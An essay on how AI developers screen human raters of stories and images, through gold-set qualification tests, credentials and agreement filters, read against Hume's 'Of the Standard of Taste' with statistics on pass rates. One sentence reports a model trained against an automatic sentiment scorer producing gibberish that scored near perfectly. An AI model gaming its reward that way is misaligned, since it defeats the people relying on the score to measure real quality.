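# Screening raters of creative work by agreement, and Hume's true judges

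## How raters are chosen, and what Hume meant by a true judge

AI systems that write stories or make pictures learn partly from human judgments of quality. Companies and researchers pay raters, whom many papers call annotators or labelers, to compare a model's outputs and say which is better. Developers usually screen raters first, often by checking whether a candidate agrees with somebody else. In a 1757 essay, the Scottish philosopher David Hume took up the related problem of whose taste should carry weight when tastes differ, and how anyone would recognise such a person. Developers do not generally cite Hume, so comparing their methods with his essay is an interpretation.

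Suppose a company tests a candidate rater by asking which of two short stories, written to the same prompt, is better. One has a tight plot and a twist at the end. The other is slower, and little happens in it. The candidate chooses the slower story, but the answer key has the other one, so the company counts the choice as a mistake and, after a few more like it, rejects the candidate. Developers have screened raters of images and of language-model answers in much this way. With the two stories, though, it is not obvious what the candidate got wrong.

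### From a choice to a trained model

Developers begin by collecting many such clicks. In an early experiment with fiction at OpenAI, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019) showed raters a passage from a book with four machine-written continuations and asked which was the most vividly descriptive. Raters now usually compare two options.

The choices then go into a reward model, a second model that reads an output and returns a number for how good it is. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) names the common assumption behind the fitting, the Bradley–Terry model. If stories A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the chance that a rater prefers A is

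$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Two stories with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. A story with a lead of 1 has about a 73 percent chance of being preferred, and one with a lead of 2 has about an 88 percent chance. Fitting adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, so the scores depend on who is in the pool. If 60 percent of raters prefer story A, its best-fitting lead, for that pair alone, is about 0.4. With the same two stories, removing enough dissenters that 90 percent of the remaining raters prefer A raises the lead to about 2.2.

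The last step is to train the writing model itself. It produces text, the reward model scores it, and the training procedure makes high-scoring text more likely. Ziegler and colleagues added a penalty for diverging too far from the original model. Without it, a model they trained against an automatic scorer of positive sentiment produced gibberish that scored nearly perfectly. With the penalty and only 5,000 human choices, they trained a model whose descriptive continuations people preferred to the original model's 86 percent of the time. Because a few thousand choices can change a model this much, there is reason to care who makes them.

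Raters compare outputs because absolute scores are hard to compare across raters. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), raters who scored images one at a time gave average marks from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of marks at the extremes of the scale ranged from 10 percent for one rater to 81 percent for another. Rankings from paired choices correlated more closely with the group's consensus (0.78 to 0.92) than the scores did (0.71 to 0.87). Comparison mostly removes differences in how raters use a scale, but differences in what they like remain. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven raters each compared 60 pairs of stories without the option of a tie, and raters varied more than pairs did in 12 of 18 statistical fits.

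### Where the filters sit

Candidates take a qualification test before doing any paid rating. Their score is usually how often their answers match gold judgments, which are answers the developers treat as correct. A collection of items with gold judgments is called a gold set. In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) had 20 professional artists judge 600 pairs of images. Candidates then had to match the artists on at least 16 of 20 pairs drawn at random from that set. Someone guessing by coin toss would pass about six times in a thousand. Gold judgments can also come from the researchers themselves. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper from OpenAI, candidates ranked model outputs, and the researchers set a soft cutoff of 75 percent agreement with their own rankings.

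Developers can also require credentials, screening candidates by their history instead of their answers. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* (2026) describes job advertisements for AI training that seek professional writing experience, and one journalist who had worked on xAI's chatbot Grok recalled many writers among the staff. The raters for *StoryAlign* (2026), a project on reward models for fiction, were students majoring in English. For *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), screenwriters judged the 500 story pairs used to test the reward model. The seven raters in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth* were chosen from 70 applicants, partly for their experience reviewing short stories.

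An agreement filter usually comes after the judgments are collected, and removes raters or items whose judgments differ too much. The filter is based on inter-annotator agreement, which is how often, or how far beyond chance, raters give the same judgment on the same item. Ma and colleagues had 9 to 19 people judge each pair and trained only on pairs where confidence in the shared verdict exceeded 95 percent. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) presents a benchmark of 1,800 pairs of creative texts for testing, not training, reward models. It includes a pair only if at least two of three raters preferred the same text and the scores differed by at least one point on a four-point scale.

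In practice, projects combine these filters. Candidates for *Beyond Correctness* first had to critique sample texts and give reasons in line with the project's rubric, then complete eight hours of training that included 50 examples with a consensus answer. For the 2019 experiment, the contractor Scale AI used agreement twice. It chose test items on which several trusted raters already agreed, then slipped them into the ordinary work and dropped freelancers who did badly on them.

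All this can make judgments more consistent, or more reliable, as researchers put it. Hume is useful on the question of validity, which is whether consistent judgments also reflect how good the stories are.

### Hume's problem

Hume observes in *Of the Standard of Taste* that tastes vary even more than they appear to. Everyone praises elegance and blames affectation, but critics disagree about particular works because they mean different things by those words. Raters told to reward "stylistic flair" may disagree for the same reason. In *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), a study of machine-written feedback on fiction, raters agreed almost perfectly on whether a piece of feedback contained praise or suggestions (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.95, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance). When the feedback called a story perfect as it stood, they agreed only a little better than chance on whether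 that was right (alpha of 0.15).

In the essay, Hume tries to reconcile two conflicting convictions. The first is that beauty is something people feel. It is "no quality in things themselves", and a feeling, unlike an opinion about a matter of fact, refers to nothing outside itself that could show it to be false. The second is that some judgments of taste are plainly worse than others. Hume thinks it as absurd to rank John Ogilby, a minor poet, equal to Milton as to think a molehill as high as the peak of Tenerife. He therefore looks for a standard that can confirm one feeling and condemn another.

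He limits the second conviction: we forget the natural equality of tastes when the works are far apart, but admit it on some occasions where they "seem near an equality". Training pairs are often near equals. Ziegler and colleagues point out that pairs of similar outputs, all from one model, play a large role in their training, and that their questions have no unambiguous right answer. When two of the researchers, who had designed the task, independently chose the happiest of four continuations, they agreed about 62 percent of the time; chance would give 25 percent. The two stories the candidate has to compare may well be more like these continuations than like Ogilby and Milton.

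Hume resolves the problem by considering the condition of the person judging. He argues that some qualities in works are naturally fit to please human beings, but that this pleasure is easily disturbed and many people are in no state to feel it. A man with a fever, for example, would not insist that his palate can judge flavors. The standard of taste is therefore what people feel when nothing is wrong with their perception, so Hume looks for such people.

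### The five traits

He finds that a true judge needs five things.

Delicacy is the ability to notice and respond to every ingredient of a work, even in small amounts and mixed with others. Hume illustrates it with a story from *Don Quixote*, in which two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste wine from a cask. Both think the wine is good, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. People laugh at them both until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

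Practice sharpens this sense. A newcomer to an art has only confused feelings about it, and even an experienced reader should read an important work more than once, since the first reading comes with a "flutter or hurry of thought". Comparison gives a sense of proportion, because a person who has seen only crude painting will admire it. Hume thinks that only someone familiar with what different ages and nations have admired can give a work its proper rank.

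To be free from prejudice, the critic must take up the position of the audience that the work addresses, which may be foreign or ancient, and must also hold no grudge against the author. Strong sense, finally, is the plain good reasoning the critic needs to consider the parts of a long work together and to judge whether the work achieves its purpose, which is to persuade in oratory and to please in poetry.

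Few people have all five. For Hume, the "joint verdict" of those who do is the true standard of taste and beauty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* takes this to mean a consensus of qualified judges across periods and cultures, rather than the opinion of living critics. It also describes a dispute over whether Hume meant real, fallible people or ideal critics who would never disagree. Only the first reading is of much use to anyone hiring raters.

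Windsor (2023) points out in *Not Circular* that delicacy is the only one of the true judge's traits that belongs to taste proper. People improve it through practice and comparison. Strong sense and freedom from prejudice belong to reason, so one can look for them without first settling which works are good. An employer could in principle test a candidate's reasoning without a gold set of stories. Delicacy is harder to test, because the obvious evidence for it is how the person judges works of art.

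### How such judges are to be known

Hume acknowledges that true judges are hard to identify. He asks where they can be found and by what marks they are "to be known", and he calls these questions embarrassing. He answers that they are questions of fact, not of feeling. When people disagree about whether someone has good sense and a delicate imagination, he says, they should do as they do with other disputed facts: offer the best arguments they can and be patient with those who disagree. He thinks it enough for his purpose to have shown that not all tastes are on an equal footing. A few paragraphs later he is more optimistic and says that people of delicate taste are easy to pick out in society by the soundness of their understanding, which may have been true among the people he knew but gives someone recruiting raters little guidance.

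He does propose one test, and it is a test by agreement. The best way of ascertaining delicacy, he writes, is to appeal to models and principles that rest on "the uniform consent and experience of nations and ages". On its face this is close to a qualification test: set the candidate's response beside an approved answer. The wording is narrower than that, though. Hume is talking about delicacy only, not about all five traits. He appeals to principles as well as models. And the consent he wants is very long and very wide. Homer pleased readers in Athens and Rome and still pleased them in Paris and London two thousand years later, whereas authority or prejudice can give a bad poet a temporary vogue. Twenty artists at one moment are a much smaller body of evidence, although a developer could try to build a gold set from works with a record more like Homer's. (Some commentators object that the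 argument goes in a circle, with good judges picking out good art and good art picking out good judges.)

The procedure differs too. Hume corrects a bad critic by stating a principle of art and illustrating it with examples whose effect the critic admits to feeling. He then shows that the same principle covers the case where the critic felt nothing, so the critic has to conclude from his own responses that the fault is his. A candidate who matches 15 pairs out of 20 gets no such demonstration. The training for *Beyond Correctness*, in which raters discussed their disagreements over the consensus examples as a group, is closer to Hume's procedure.

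### Differences nobody is to blame for

Hume expects some disagreement even among good judges, and he traces it to two sources. One is temperament, which changes with age, so a reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. Temperament also affects whether people prefer the sublime or raillery, and concise prose or rich. The other source is the manners and opinions of one's own age and country, which is why comedy doesn't transfer easily from one age or country to another. Hume calls such preferences "innocent and unavoidable" and says no standard can decide between them.

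Hume allows a critic to prefer one kind of writing, but considers it an error to approve of only that kind and condemn the rest. His allowance also does not cover works that show vicious conduct without any sign of disapproval, because he counts that omission as a real defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Hume must therefore say which disagreements are blameless and which come from prejudice.

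An employer who marks answers against a key usually can't tell why a candidate disagreed with it. A candidate who chose the slower story may lack practice or may like slow stories by temperament, but the answer is marked wrong either way. Age and country also affect preferences in real pools of raters. Of the nineteen InstructGPT raters who answered a survey, about three quarters were under 35, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia. Nothing in Hume suggests that they were bad judges, but he would expect them to lean towards different favourites than a pool of fifty-year-olds from somewhere else.

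The table below sets the filters beside Hume's traits. The matching is an interpretation, and "could be evidence of" is meant weakly.

| Filter | Trait it could be evidence of |
|---|---|
| Qualification test | Delicacy, if the gold judgments are sound; some strong sense, where candidates must give written reasons |
| Credential requirement | Practice, and perhaps comparison within the field of training |
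| Agreement filter | Freedom from a prejudice peculiar to one rater |
| None of the three | Comparison across ages and nations; freedom from a prejudice that the whole pool shares |

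## Qualification tests scored against gold judgments

A company can mark a candidate wrong for preferring the slower of two stories only if somebody has already judged the same pair and preferred the other one. The result of a qualification test therefore depends on the taste of whoever made the gold judgments. It also depends on factors such as how many items each candidate sees and how many mismatches the company allows.

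### Who supplies the gold judgments

HPSv3, the reward model for images, is a good example because Ma and colleagues published most of the numbers. Each item in their gold set is a pair of images with the same text prompt. Over the 600 pairs, the twenty artists reached what the paper calls an 80 percent convergence rate. Ma and colleagues give no formula for convergence and do not explain how they turned a split among the artists into one gold judgment. If they used a majority vote, the obvious method, a pair that divided the artists eleven to nine would count as much as a pair on which all twenty agreed, and a candidate who sided with the nine would lose a point.

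An earlier project, *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), screened annotators for an image reward model. Candidates studied guidelines and examples that the researchers had prepared, then took a test. The researchers measured how often each candidate agreed with them, and how often with the "annotator ensemble", meaning whichever image most annotators preferred. They rejected candidates with low agreement but published no cutoff.

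The agreement figures from that project suggest how high a cutoff could reasonably go. The researchers agreed with one another on 71.2 percent of comparisons. Hired raters agreed with the researchers 65.3 percent of the time, which is also how often they agreed with each other. A candidate can hardly be expected to match a researcher more often than another researcher does, so a demand for 80 percent would have made little sense here. (One figure is odd. Hired raters matched the ensemble only 53.9 percent of the time, although a majority verdict should be easier to agree with than a single person's. Xu and colleagues offer no explanation.)

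This test partly measured attention to rules. Under the guidelines, Spider-Man should have only two legs, and a realistic, harmless image usually beats one that follows the prompt more closely. A candidate who ranks a three-legged Spider-Man first has probably missed something, whatever their taste. Xu and colleagues grant that a thousand readers have a thousand Hamlets, but think that raters of images can reach a consensus, especially when the criteria are objective. That seems right for mistakes about legs, but an agreement score adds those mistakes to differences over color and mood, so it does not show which kind of mismatch a candidate had.

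Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) used 50 labelers and 7 quality checkers, all contractors, for *Human Preference Score v2*, the predecessor of HPSv3. Each new labeler ranked 300 groups of images. The checkers reviewed at least a tenth of the work and recorded how often the labeler's first choice was among their own top two. This measure is lenient, because a random pick from a group of four images, the usual size in their training data, would succeed half the time. Wu and colleagues set no fixed standard for acceptance, because preference is subjective, and decided case by case. They could still hire a labeler with a low score who explained the choices adequately. They hired 61 percent and describe them as average annotators without special training in art, though a table in the same paper lists them as experts.

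The interview is the closest of these procedures to what Hume recommended. A checker who hears a candidate's reasons can learn whether the candidate overlooked a distorted hand or saw it and cared more about the composition, which is often impossible to know otherwise. Wu and colleagues acknowledge in their dataset's documentation that it is usually hard to tell whether people's judgments differ because of noise or because they disagree about aesthetic criteria. Three of these researchers later worked on HPSv3, which has a numerical pass mark.

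Companies still use such tests in 2026, and sometimes publish less about them. Baidu's ERNIE team (2026), in *ERNIE-Image Technical Report*, required raters to pass an "aesthetic calibration test" before they compared images. The team does not report who supplied the gold judgments, how many items the test had or what score was needed to pass. It tested raters because, it says, aesthetic sensitivity varies considerably between people and training alone cannot reliably improve it. The report contains no data on whether training helps, and Hume would have disagreed with the team, since he thought that practice sharpens delicacy. A one-line instruction told raters who passed to judge only by which image they themselves found more pleasing, so Baidu collected personal opinions from people whose taste it had already screened.

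### Twenty pairs and a pass mark

To pass, an HPSv3 candidate had to match at least 16 of 20 randomly drawn pairs. Suppose that over the whole gold set a candidate would match a share $p$ of the judgments. Because the pairs come up at random, each one gives the candidate roughly an independent chance $p$ of a match, even if some pairs are much harder than others. The number of matches then follows the binomial distribution, and the chance of passing is

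$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=16}^{20} \binom{20}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{20-k}$$

The sum adds the chances of exactly 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20 matches. The middle column of the table gives the results, and the columns on either side give those for a shorter and a longer test with the same 80 percent mark.

| Candidate's overall match rate | Passes with 8 of 10 | Passes with 16 of 20 | Passes with 80 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
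| 0.5 (guessing) | 5% | 0.6% | almost never |
| 0.6 | 17% | 5% | almost never |
| 0.7 | 38% | 24% | 2% |
| 0.8 | 68% | 63% | 56% |
| 0.9 | 93% | 96% | over 99% |

Twenty pairs are enough to catch people who click at random, but they are much less effective at sorting people who are paying attention. A candidate with a match rate of 0.7 passes about one time in four, and one with a rate of 0.8 fails more than one time in three. Allowing three attempts on fresh pairs would loosen the test further, since the candidate at 0.7 would pass at least once 56 percent of the time.

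The pass mark of 80 percent, a score of 16, is the same as the artists' convergence rate. Perhaps Ma and colleagues wanted candidates to agree with the artists about as well as the artists agreed among themselves, which is a reasonable aim. But a candidate who agrees that well on average will often score below 16 by chance. If 80 percent convergence means that a typical artist matches the gold judgments 80 percent of the time, then 37 percent of the artists would fail the test they wrote.

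That assumption matters, and the published description does not settle it. Convergence might instead mean that two artists, taken at random, agree on 80 percent of pairs. If every artist matches the gold judgment independently and at the same rate $p$, two of them agree when both match or both miss, so

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.8$$

which gives a $p$ of about 0.89. An artist would then fail only about 7 percent of the time. The 600 pairs could be a sound basis for a test or a rather harsh one, depending on what one undefined word means.

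Lowering the mark to 14 would admit 91 percent of candidates with a match rate of 0.8, but also a quarter of those at 0.6 and about 6 percent of those who guess. A longer test avoids much of that trade-off, as the last column shows. With 100 pairs, candidates at 0.7 almost never pass and candidates at 0.9 almost always do. The extra pairs only measure agreement with twenty artists more precisely, and they give no reason to think that a good judge of images would have a match rate of 0.9 rather than 0.7.

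If the artists were unanimous on 60 percent of the pairs and evenly split on the rest, they would match the gold judgments 80 percent of the time overall, and all the mismatches would fall on the split pairs. A typical test would then contain twelve clear pairs and eight contested ones. A careful candidate would get all twelve clear pairs right and need four of the other eight to pass. A careful candidate who has no view about the contested pairs and tosses a coin would pass about 64 percent of the time, and one who consistently prefers the kind of image that narrowly lost would do worse. Real gold sets are surely less tidy. Still, in any set with many close pairs, careful candidates will pass or fail largely on the items that the gold judges found hardest to agree about.

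A developer could leave such items out, as Scale AI did when it chose test items for the 2019 fiction experiment. A test made only of clear pairs is fairer to the unusual candidate but measures delicacy less well, since almost everybody can see the difference between the two items in each pair.

Qualification tests for raters of writing often ask for scores instead of choices, and then candidates are judged by how well their scores correlate with the gold scores. For *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) recruited people to rate summaries for informativeness, faithfulness to the source, coherence and conciseness. Candidates scored 20 samples that experts had already scored, and had to reach a correlation of at least 0.65 with the experts on all four dimensions. Only 167 of 787 candidates (21 percent) passed.

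Correlation has one advantage over counting matches: it ignores severity. A candidate who gives every summary exactly one point less than the experts correlates with them perfectly. But 20 samples leave a lot of room for luck here too, and passing on four dimensions is harder than passing on one. By the usual approximation, with one score per sample, a candidate whose true correlation with the experts is 0.8 would pass the 0.65 cutoff on a single dimension about nine times in ten. If the errors on the four dimensions were independent, the same candidate would pass on all four only about two times in three. Some of the 620 people who failed were probably about as good as some who passed. Liu and colleagues also applied the same cutoff to faithfulness, which a rater can check against the source document, and coherence, which is closer to what Hume meant by a feeling.

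### When a mismatch is a mistake

A pass mark is easier to justify when the answers are facts. *CounterCount* (2026), a study of how AI models count things in pictures, tested candidate annotators on images with known counts and required a score of 0.875, which allows one error in eight trials. The researchers explain that requiring a perfect score would have wrongly rejected about a fifth of otherwise excellent annotators, who made a single slip. That figure is plausible, since someone who counts correctly 97 percent of the time will make at least one mistake in eight images about 22 percent of the time. The researchers could reason this way because they knew which answers were slips. Ma and colleagues could not have made the same calculation for their artists without first deciding that an artist in the minority had made an error.

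*SafeTutors* (2026), which evaluates AI tutors in mathematics and science, screened candidates with short tests that required 8 out of 10 to pass. In one, half the questions were well formed and half had factual errors, ambiguous wording or an unrealistic level of difficulty. In another, candidates confirmed or rejected labels for the kind of risk in exchanges between a student and a tutor. Of 33 people recruited from a crowdsourcing site for a simplified version of the risk test, 24 passed. The pass mark was the same whether the gold judgments were plain fact (the question contains an error) or closer to opinion (the exchange belongs in this risk category).

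Some creative projects ask raters a factual question about a work of art. *TangPoetryBench* (2026), a benchmark for images generated from classical Chinese poems, required a minimum accuracy on a recognition task and checked for people who answered too fast or gave the same answer every time. Experts scored 82.7 percent on the recognition task and crowd workers 75.0 percent, which the researchers take as a sign that it requires real familiarity with the poems. The gap is smaller than one might expect. If those were match rates on a test with the HPSv3 pass mark, the typical expert would pass about 74 percent of the time and the typical crowd worker about 41 percent. The task measures something relevant, since Hume's critic must know the works that different ages have admired, but a person can recognize the poem in a picture without being able to judge whether the picture is good.

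A researcher can also create a pair with a known right answer by deliberately changing a work. For *DramaGrow* (2026), a benchmark for judges of multi-episode drama scripts, five raters judged 30 pairs made this way, without knowing which pairs contained an intervention. The researchers had set a threshold of 75 percent in advance, and all five raters exceeded it. The researchers also used the raters' majority judgments to check the interventions, and found that 27 of the 30 had worked as intended. On the other three pairs, a rater who gave the "wrong" answer may have read the scripts correctly. Few gold sets of preferences are checked this way, with raters' answers treated as evidence about the items as well as the raters.

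### From the test to the training data

Candidates who passed the HPSv3 test worked on the main dataset, where 9 to 19 of them judged each pair by aesthetics, fit with the prompt and overall coherence. The researchers call them specialists and experts. The group included college students, freelancers, teachers and engineers as well as artists, so many of them seem to have counted as experts because they passed the test.

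Ma and colleagues then filtered the pairs by agreement, but they report two different thresholds. They give 90 percent when introducing the dataset and in the supplement, and 95 percent when describing the training data. The first could be for entering the dataset and the second for training, but the researchers do not describe two steps. They also write that they imposed "no fixed acceptance standard" because preference is subjective, shortly after stating that candidates must match 16 of 20 pairs. Wu and colleagues had used nearly the same words about their case-by-case hiring, where they were accurate. In HPSv3, the words may mean only that the team did not mark individual choices in the main dataset as right or wrong.

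It is also unclear what had to exceed 95 percent. It can't have been the share of raters who chose the same image, because every panel would then have had to be unanimous (one dissenter among 19 lowers the share to 94.7 percent), and two examples in the supplement were not. In one, 8 of 9 raters (88.9 percent) gave the same answer and the pair received a confidence score of 0.98. In the other, 18 of 19 raters agreed and the score was 0.95, so the pair with less agreement scored higher. The score may take account of each rater's reliability, since the examples also mention a "capability" score, but only one of the nine raters and three of the nineteen had one, and Ma and colleagues do not define it.

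As evidence that the whole procedure worked, the paper reports average convergence of 76.5 percent for the new dataset, against 59.9 percent for the one behind HPSv2. It concludes that the new annotations are more reliable, but the comparison is weaker evidence for this than it looks.

Wu and colleagues reported that two people agreed 78.1 percent of the time on the test set of the same older dataset, so the figure of 59.9 percent must come from a different measure or from different pairs. The 76.5 percent is also puzzling, because if every pair in the new dataset had at least 90 percent of its raters on one side, two randomly chosen raters would agree more than 80 percent of the time. Ma and colleagues presumably computed convergence before filtering, or in some other way.

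Agreement depends heavily on which images people see. In the HPSv2 test set, raters agreed 93.1 percent of the time when comparing images from GLIDE, a weak early generator, with images from the much better Stable Diffusion 2.0. They agreed only 61.6 percent of the time when comparing FuseDream with VQGAN+CLIP, two generators of similar quality. The same raters produced both figures, and the difference is almost twice the gap that Ma and colleagues attribute to better annotation. Their new dataset deliberately covers a wider range of quality, from old generators to professional photographs, and this alone could raise agreement. Better raters may also have helped, but testing that would require showing the same pairs to people who had passed the test and people who had not taken it.

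The finished reward model doesn't isolate the effect of the test either, because the test screened the raters for less than half of its training data. Of about 1.5 million training pairs, 652,000 came from the new comparisons. Another 470,000 came from ImageReward and Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of choices by visitors to a web application, and 150,000 came from users of the image generator Midjourney who had picked a favorite among their own results. The last 250,000 came from the HPSv2 dataset. To select them, Ma and colleagues curated a "golden" training set by hand, trained a filtering model on it, and used that model to decide which pairs to keep. This step used a gold set to screen existing judgments without retesting the people who had made them.

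The resulting model predicted human choices 76.9 percent of the time on held-out pairs from its own dataset, compared with 66.6 percent for a version trained only on the HPSv2 data. On ImageReward's test pairs, the full model reached 66.8 percent, slightly more than the 65.5 percent for a version trained on ImageReward alone. So what the model learned from the mixture carries over to raters whom other people screened in other ways, which suggests that it learned more than what twenty artists liked. How much the test contributed to this is unknown, because the versions' training data also differ in images and amount.

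### Whether screened raters judge differently

The closest to a direct comparison is OpenAI's screening for InstructGPT. Besides the 75 percent agreement on rankings, candidates had to flag sensitive text as the researchers did and write careful responses to sensitive requests, with a soft cutoff for the responses of an average of 6 on a 7-point scale. Candidates also reported which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. The researchers considered all of this and made the final selection subjectively.

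OpenAI also hired a second group of labelers from the same vendors. These held-out labelers took no screening test and produced no training data. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that they agreed with each other 77.3 ± 1.3 percent of the time, compared with 72.6 ± 1.5 percent for the labelers who had passed a screening test of agreement.

The researchers wanted people who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups and good at spotting harmful outputs, and consensus was not the test's main aim. People chosen for noticing more may find more to disagree about. Sancho's two kinsmen disagreed about the wine, though both had better palates than anyone who laughed at them. This was not a controlled experiment, but the result counts against the assumption that a qualification test makes a pool of raters more consistent. It leaves open which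 group's judgments were better.

In the paper's main comparison, the unscreened labelers preferred InstructGPT's outputs to those of the older GPT-3 at about the same rate as the screened ones. This shows that the training had not merely fitted one small group's preferences. But the screened labelers preferred the biggest InstructGPT model to the plain GPT-3 of the same size 85 percent of the time, and almost any attentive person would notice such a large difference in quality. The comparison therefore cannot show whether screening matters when raters choose between two good stories.

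Baidu's experience suggests that people can pass the same test and still have different standards. Its ERNIE team ranked images by tournament, pairing images with similar results so far in each round. When several raters shared a tournament, the results were inconsistent, which the team attributed to their implicit standards interfering with one another. The team then had each rater complete a whole tournament alone, using a separate set of images. This keeps each rater's rankings coherent but does not give the raters a common standard.

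Similar caution applies to the team's main result, a comparison of its new image-scoring model with three existing ones on a new benchmark of 1,000 images. The new model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the human ratings, while the best of the others reached about 0.45. But Baidu required raters for both the benchmark and the training data to pass the same calibration test, so the new model had the advantage of learning from people selected in the same way as those whose ratings it was tested against. It may also be the better model, as Baidu believes, and the team gives examples of the other models' quirks, such as a bias toward black-and-white photographs. A second set of ratings, from competent people who had never taken Baidu's test, would help separate the two explanations.

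Some projects set no pass mark. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* in effect relied on the raters' backgrounds instead, using fifteen domain experts, five for each category of painting. The researchers gave them reference images, taken from outside the set to be rated, to show what each score from 1 to 5 should mean. After reviewing the experts' finished work, the researchers excluded nobody.

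## Credentials as evidence of good taste

An employer who hires raters on their credentials relies on an earlier judgment by someone else, such as an editor, a prize jury, a university or the people who buy books, so the employer does not need a gold set. How much the employer can learn about a person's taste from credentials depends on who made that judgment and what they were judging.

### What companies ask for

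An unusually demanding example is xAI's *Writing Specialist*, an advertisement for people to evaluate, correct and write text for the company's chatbot Grok. Fiction writers had to meet at least two of five conditions:

- publishing deals for novels with major houses
- novel sales above 50,000 copies, not counting free promotions
- ten or more short stories in major outlets, such as *The New Yorker* or the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*
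- recognition from a major award, for instance as a finalist for a Hugo or a Nebula
- critical acclaim, such as a starred review in *Kirkus* or *Publishers Weekly*

Applicants had to prove their claims with web addresses, ISBNs or award sites, and xAI warned that it would bar anyone who made an unverifiable claim from applying again. It offered applicants in the United States $40 to $125 an hour.

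Sales are the only one of the five credentials that a writer can earn without the approval of an editor, a jury or a critic. Since applicants needed two, nobody could qualify on sales alone. A self-published novelist with a million sales and no reviews in the trade press would have failed, even though one with a big publisher, a starred review and hardly any readers would have passed. According to a second version of xAI's *Writing Specialist*, screenwriters could qualify by popularity, with ten episodes that had a combined ten million views on a service such as YouTube.

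xAI required poets applying for the job to have an advanced degree, a history of awards or fellowships, and publications showing mastery of traditional forms. It told poets who had published mainly free verse not to apply, because the job required a deep understanding of classical forms. The A.V. Club's *xAI is hiring the world's most overqualified "AI writing" babysitters* pointed out that this would exclude Walt Whitman. The rule makes some sense if the work consists of checking whether a poem follows the rules of a form such as the villanelle. But a poet's publications show what the poet chose to write, which is weak evidence of what the poet can recognize or enjoy.

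By November 2026 Grok's developer, SpaceXSI, was advertising a similar job, *AI Tutor, Writing*, on easier terms. Applicants need two writing samples and either five years of professional writing or equivalent results that outsiders can verify. Novel deals, sales and awards are now preferred, not required, and the top American rate is $75 an hour. SpaceXSI does not explain the change.

Surge AI chose judges for Hemingway-bench, a ranking of AI models by how well they write, on both credentials and track record. The judges were professional screenwriters, poets, speechwriters, copyeditors and other experienced writers. They had also scored well at both writing and evaluating writing across hundreds of tasks on Surge's own platform. They made over 5,000 blind comparisons. Surge contrasts them with visitors to the public voting site LMArena, who often spend only seconds on a choice, and with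 the automated grader behind another leaderboard, EQ-Bench. That grader agreed with expert writers as little as 43 percent of the time, below the 50 percent expected by chance when choosing between two answers.

Surge sells expert ratings to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. It also does not explain how it calculates platform scores. If those scores depend on agreement with other raters, the judges had in effect already been screened for agreement.

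The reasons Surge's judges wrote down are more persuasive evidence of good taste than their résumés. One judge rejected a story partly because it had four metaphors in its first five sentences. The user had also asked for a story about going from high school to college, and this one continued until the narrator had a law degree and an ex-wife. Readers can check both complaints without any writing credentials.

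### Whose judgment a credential records

| Credential | Who decided | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Award or nomination | A jury | Agreement among a few specialists, usually about one work |
| Book deal or magazine story | An editor | A professional's willingness to spend money or space on the work |
| Starred review | A critic | One more professional opinion, often of a book an editor had already chosen |
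| Sales or views | Buyers and viewers | The choices of many people, most of them outside the profession |
| Years of work, or a degree | Employers, clients or teachers | Practice, and probably wide reading |
| Score on a rating platform | The platform or its clients | Practice at judging, and perhaps earlier agreement with other raters |

Awards, deals and reviews all reflect earlier agreement among gatekeepers. A novelist's endorsements are connected, because publishers promote the novels they buy and send them to reviewers and juries, and prizes lead to further deals. Radboud University's *Author background influences literary debut prizes*, an account of doctoral research by Anne Oerlemans on Dutch prizes for first books, notes that publishers are more likely to consider a winner's second book commercially viable. Oerlemans also found that juries assess the author as well as the book,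 which lowers some authors' chances of winning.

Sales provide evidence from people outside the profession, but juries influence sales too. *The Matthew Effect in Literary Careers* (Marchesi, Ponzo and colleagues, 2026) studied 809 Italian novelists who had appeared on a weekly bestseller list between 1975 and 2025. Winning the Strega Prize, Italy's most prestigious literary award, kept a book on the list for about 25 extra weeks. Under a rule like xAI's, one jury's decision could therefore give a novelist both of the required qualifications, the award and the sales that followed from it.

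Marchesi and colleagues argue that prizes and sales reflect different kinds of success, partly because the two are only weakly correlated. They found a correlation of 0.22 between whether a book's author had already won the prize and whether the author had already had a book on the bestseller list for at least nine weeks. This correlation is less informative than it looks, because only 8.5 percent of the books came after a prize and 51 percent came after a bestseller, so it could not have exceeded about 0.30. The same figures imply that about 87 percent of the books that came after a prize also came after a bestseller.

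Their better evidence comes from the authors' later books. After a long-running bestseller, an author's later books stayed on the list about seven weeks longer than the earlier ones had, but after a prize they did no better than before. Readers who bought a book because a jury praised it apparently did not usually buy the author's next one.

Degrees and years of work are closer to the practice and comparison that Hume wanted. They still depend on selection by other people, because somebody had to admit the student or keep paying the writer.

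### The luck in a jury's verdict

A prize is evidence of quality only to the extent that the jury responded to quality. This is usually hard to measure, but the Queen Elisabeth piano competition in Belgium made it possible to measure one source of luck, the order in which the pianists play. About 85 pianists compete, and the twelve finalists play two per evening over six evenings. The organizers draw the order at random before the competition starts and keep it throughout, so it is unrelated to how well anyone plays.

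*Expert opinion and compensation* (Ginsburgh and van Ours, 2002) used eleven consecutive competitions to test whether a high placing helps a pianist's career or whether better pianists simply get both higher placings and better careers. *Awards, Success and Aesthetic Quality in the Arts* (Ginsburgh, 2003) reports that among the 132 finalists, who competed between 1952 and 1991, those who played on the opening evening, or first on any evening, were less likely to rank near the top. Ginsburgh suggests that because every finalist plays a concerto composed for the occasion, the judges may be more severe until they get used to it.

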